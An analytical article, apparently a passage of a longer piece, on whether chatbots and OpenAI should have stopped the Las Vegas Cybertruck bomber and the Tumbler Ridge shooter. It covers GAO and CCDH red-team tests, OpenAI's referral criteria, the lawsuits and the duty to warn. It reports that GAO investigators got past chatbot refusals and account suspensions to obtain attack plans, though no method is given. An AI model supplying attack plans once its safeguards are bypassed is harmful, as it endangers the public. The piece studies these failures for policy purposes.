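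In every case, the GAO investigators' requests triggered a safeguard, whether a denial, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, and the investigators got around it. The weakness GAO found was therefore that the safeguards did not keep up a refusal against someone determined. Livelsberger wrote in plain English and used no tricks, and he does not seem to have met a refusal that he needed to get around.

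GAO ran the test once on each chatbot, so the results showed that people could get such plans but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. GAO did not disclose which chatbot gave which plan, so ChatGPT may have been one of the two that helped with a bomb or one of the two that helped with the grid.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually, have several layers of protection, and had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that GAO's summary page describes the companies' replies only in general terms, with no individual statements. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, was not fully reassured and told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

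### A user who may have revealed nothing

CCDH's report cites Livelsberger as a real case of the danger. But the chatbots' answers in its test were so hard to defend because the testers had announced a violent plan, which Livelsberger's reported questions did not do. GAO's investigators asked for attack plans, and their requests set off safeguards every time. A chatbot could refuse all of the testers' and investigators' requests and still answer everything Livelsberger is known to have asked.

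The tests make it unsurprising that he got answers. If ChatGPT helped users who said they were planning attacks 61% of the time in late 2025, it would probably have answered someone who didn't mention an attack at least as often. This does not establish that answering him was wrong. If he stated his purpose in any of the questions in the unpublished logs, CCDH's results would be much more relevant and OpenAI's defence much weaker.

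A test closer to his case would give chatbots lists of questions like his, with no stated aim, and lists from campers, target shooters and people buying fireworks for a party. Researchers would then measure how much dangerous detail each chatbot provided and how many ordinary users it refused. The journalists who retyped his questions in January 2025 did a small part of this, but they had no questions from ordinary users for comparison.

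Judging by the reported wording alone, ChatGPT had no good reason to refuse the questions about state law or where to shop. People also have good reasons to ask about anonymous phones, such as hiding from a violent partner. ChatGPT had reason to withhold details about amounts and about setting off explosives from anyone, and more reason if those questions came in the same conversation as the one about the phone. It may have withheld them. OpenAI mentioned warnings in its statement but did not say that ChatGPT had left anything out.

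## Whether OpenAI should have noticed and told the police

A company can review what a user typed after its chatbot has answered. Livelsberger asked ChatGPT his questions on December 27, so OpenAI had five days before the explosion to notice them and call the police.

### What OpenAI knew before the explosion

OpenAI learned that the bomber was a user after police had identified him, according to a February 2026 New York Times article syndicated in The Star as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. An OpenAI investigator looked him up and found his questions, and the company gave the chat logs to the Las Vegas police. This is presumably part of what OpenAI meant when it told CBS News in January 2025 that it was working with law enforcement.

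The Star does not report whether an automated system had flagged the account before the explosion. The investigator had to check, so probably nobody at OpenAI had identified the bomber as a danger. But a system might have raised an alert that nobody read or that someone dismissed.

OpenAI does not seem to have looked very hard for people like him. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told the Times that the team mainly reported child-exploitation material to the police, as federal law requires. After the explosion, OpenAI created AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform that alerts staff when a user's activity seems to be growing more alarming. OpenAI may have had other detection tools before then.

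It is also unclear what rule OpenAI would have applied if someone had read the questions in time. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) sets out a rule, but OpenAI published it almost eight months after the explosion. A small team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban them, and OpenAI could refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy, so under that rule it would not have called the police about a man who revealed only that he meant to kill himself.

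### Detecting, banning and reporting

A company needs more confidence to tell the police about a user than to flag a worrying conversation or close an account, because a mistake can do more harm. If it flags a harmless conversation, a stranger may read a private chat. A mistaken ban takes away the user's access to the service, though OpenAI lets users appeal. A mistaken referral can send officers to the user's home. Storyboard18 reported that critics fear "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home.

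Closing Livelsberger's account would probably have achieved little, because he typed his reported questions within about an hour and would probably have had his answers before anyone reviewed them. Referring him to the police had a better chance of interrupting him.

Because plotters are so rare, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 would involve a real plotter. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users by the time of the Times article, so the same error rate would produce about 800,000 false alarms.

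Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. At ten minutes each, 100,000 alerts would take about 17,000 hours, or eight or nine people working for a year, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the true ones, they would be left with 72 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. Police might well accept questioning about 14 innocent people for every plotter if it could prevent a bombing.

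OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. If its detectors raise roughly as many false alarms as the hypothetical detector, its reviewers must be dismissing nearly all of them. The number of referrals does not show how many of the referred users were dangerous.

Reviewers cannot catch the ten plotters the detector missed, and in this example they mistakenly dismiss another 18. They also cannot see what a user did not type. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out.

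Marple thought a threat was in some ways easier to judge in a chat than in a search query, because people write much more to a chatbot. But some users are writing fiction, indulging a fantasy or testing the chatbot's safeguards. Livelsberger's reported questions were also so brief that they would have given a reviewer little more information than search queries would have.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

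US privacy laws generally bar technology companies from disclosing users' private communications without a judge's permission, but The Star notes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The exception allows a company to call the police but doesn't require it to. Such a requirement would be a duty to warn, usually modeled on the one courts have placed on therapists.

That duty comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises,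 or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them, telling the police or taking some other step.

According to Hoodline's *Vegas Cybertruck Blast Outside Trump Hotel Puts Heat on AI* (2026), courts have imposed a duty to warn on clinicians who learn of a specific, serious threat to identifiable victims, and legal scholars say applying it to technology companies would be novel. Livelsberger's reported questions alone would probably not have created this duty even for a therapist, because he threatened nobody in them and had not yet settled on the hotel.

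Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the confidentiality that therapy has. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, pointed out that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes Calo wondering whether the same would be appropriate when someone is "substituting chat for a therapist". This is a good reply to Altman, because a company that asks for a therapist's privilege should also accept the exception that comes with it. But it has little bearing on Livelsberger, who seems to have used ChatGPT more for shopping advice and looking things up.

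Marple wants lawmakers to go further and require chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may be linked to crime. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, and that companies are reluctant to volunteer evidence that their own products made a threat worse. GovAI's point that AI can make plotters harder to detect supports his proposal. If a plotter consults a chatbot instead of another person, the company may be the only outsider able to notice.

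Zadig agrees that companies have an ethical obligation to act but opposes a legal one. If the government compelled them to do police work, courts might treat them as its agents and their investigations as unconstitutional searches. Lawmakers could perhaps avoid this by requiring companies to report the threats they find without requiring them to search, as federal law does for child-exploitation material. But that would give companies a reason to search less.

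Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police. In the invented example, a law requiring OpenAI to pass on every alert would give the police about 1,100 reports for each real plotter, while a law covering only the alerts that remained after review would give them about 15. OpenAI has said it worries about the people in those reports, because a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who has done nothing.

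Users have also objected to the monitoring. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might call the police. If users stop confiding in the chatbot, reviewers will miss warnings, and some distressed people will lose a source of support.

### Tumbler Ridge

By then, OpenAI had faced the question of whether to tell the police about another user. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI banned it. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged managers to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided that the chats did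 not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the account only after her name became public. OpenAI had also not told anyone who might have intervened. Nobody can know whether Canadian police would have prevented the shooting if they had heard about her eight months earlier.

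In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who posed a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a chat. O'Leary acknowledged that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June, though the company made that judgment after the shooting.

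O'Leary dated work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it seems to have begun before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI then reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria, but O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated alerts. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI replaced the earlier "may refer" with a statement that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

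### The lawsuits and the proposed laws

The parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, and the families of seven victims sued in April. On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the April suits accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The September complaints also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

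Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports the claim that some employees wanted to call the police, but who overruled them and why is still in dispute. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, which also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation.

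OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November it was also arguing that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The free-speech argument seems better suited to claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

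On December 3, Judge Corley ordered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs released on December 8, with narrow redactions and without the passages on weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed, and that Corley found the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that the act does not apply, AI companies will have one fewer legal reason not to tell the police about a user. But this ruling was about sealing court records, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

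Courthouse News reported that, in another case, a federal judge had let a suit over different deaths linked to ChatGPT continue. The judge was deciding whether it could go ahead alongside a similar suit in a state court. Its claims include "failure to warn", which in product liability means that a manufacturer did not tell customers about a danger in its product. The phrase could easily be misread as a failure to alert the police to a dangerous customer.

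Lawmakers are considering new rules too. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have procedures for handling crises involving violence or self-harm, including suicide. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how its details were worked out. In the United States, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots introduced in 2026.

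### Whether the new rules would have caught Livelsberger

OpenAI's systems would be more likely to flag Livelsberger now. The company uses classifiers and reasoning models to scan what users type, and its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. His mix of questions would be sensible to flag. AutoInvestigator might be less suited to detecting him, because it looks for users who are growing more alarming, and his reported questions don't clearly do so.

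A referral to the police seems much less likely. Van Rootselaar described violence, but OpenAI saw no imminent plan. Livelsberger asked about the means and the route without mentioning violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who leaves out the target and the timing, but a reviewer must still find signs that the user may soon hurt someone. The reviewer would have had to infer this about Livelsberger from a list of purchases and technical questions.

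If the invented figures used earlier for a similar series of questions applied here, calling the police would mean reporting a hundred or more innocent people for every attacker. A reviewer might reasonably have looked further into the account or banned it, but the published questions alone would probably not have met even the looser standard. If he wrote anything about violence in the unpublished logs, a referral would have been much easier to justify.

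Police who received a referral would have found a decorated soldier on leave, with no criminal record, making apparently legal purchases. They would have had few grounds to arrest him, and he was about to leave Denver in a rented truck. Their best chance might have been a welfare check. He had been in counseling within the past year, and an officer or someone from his unit who reached him that week might have noticed that he was unwell.
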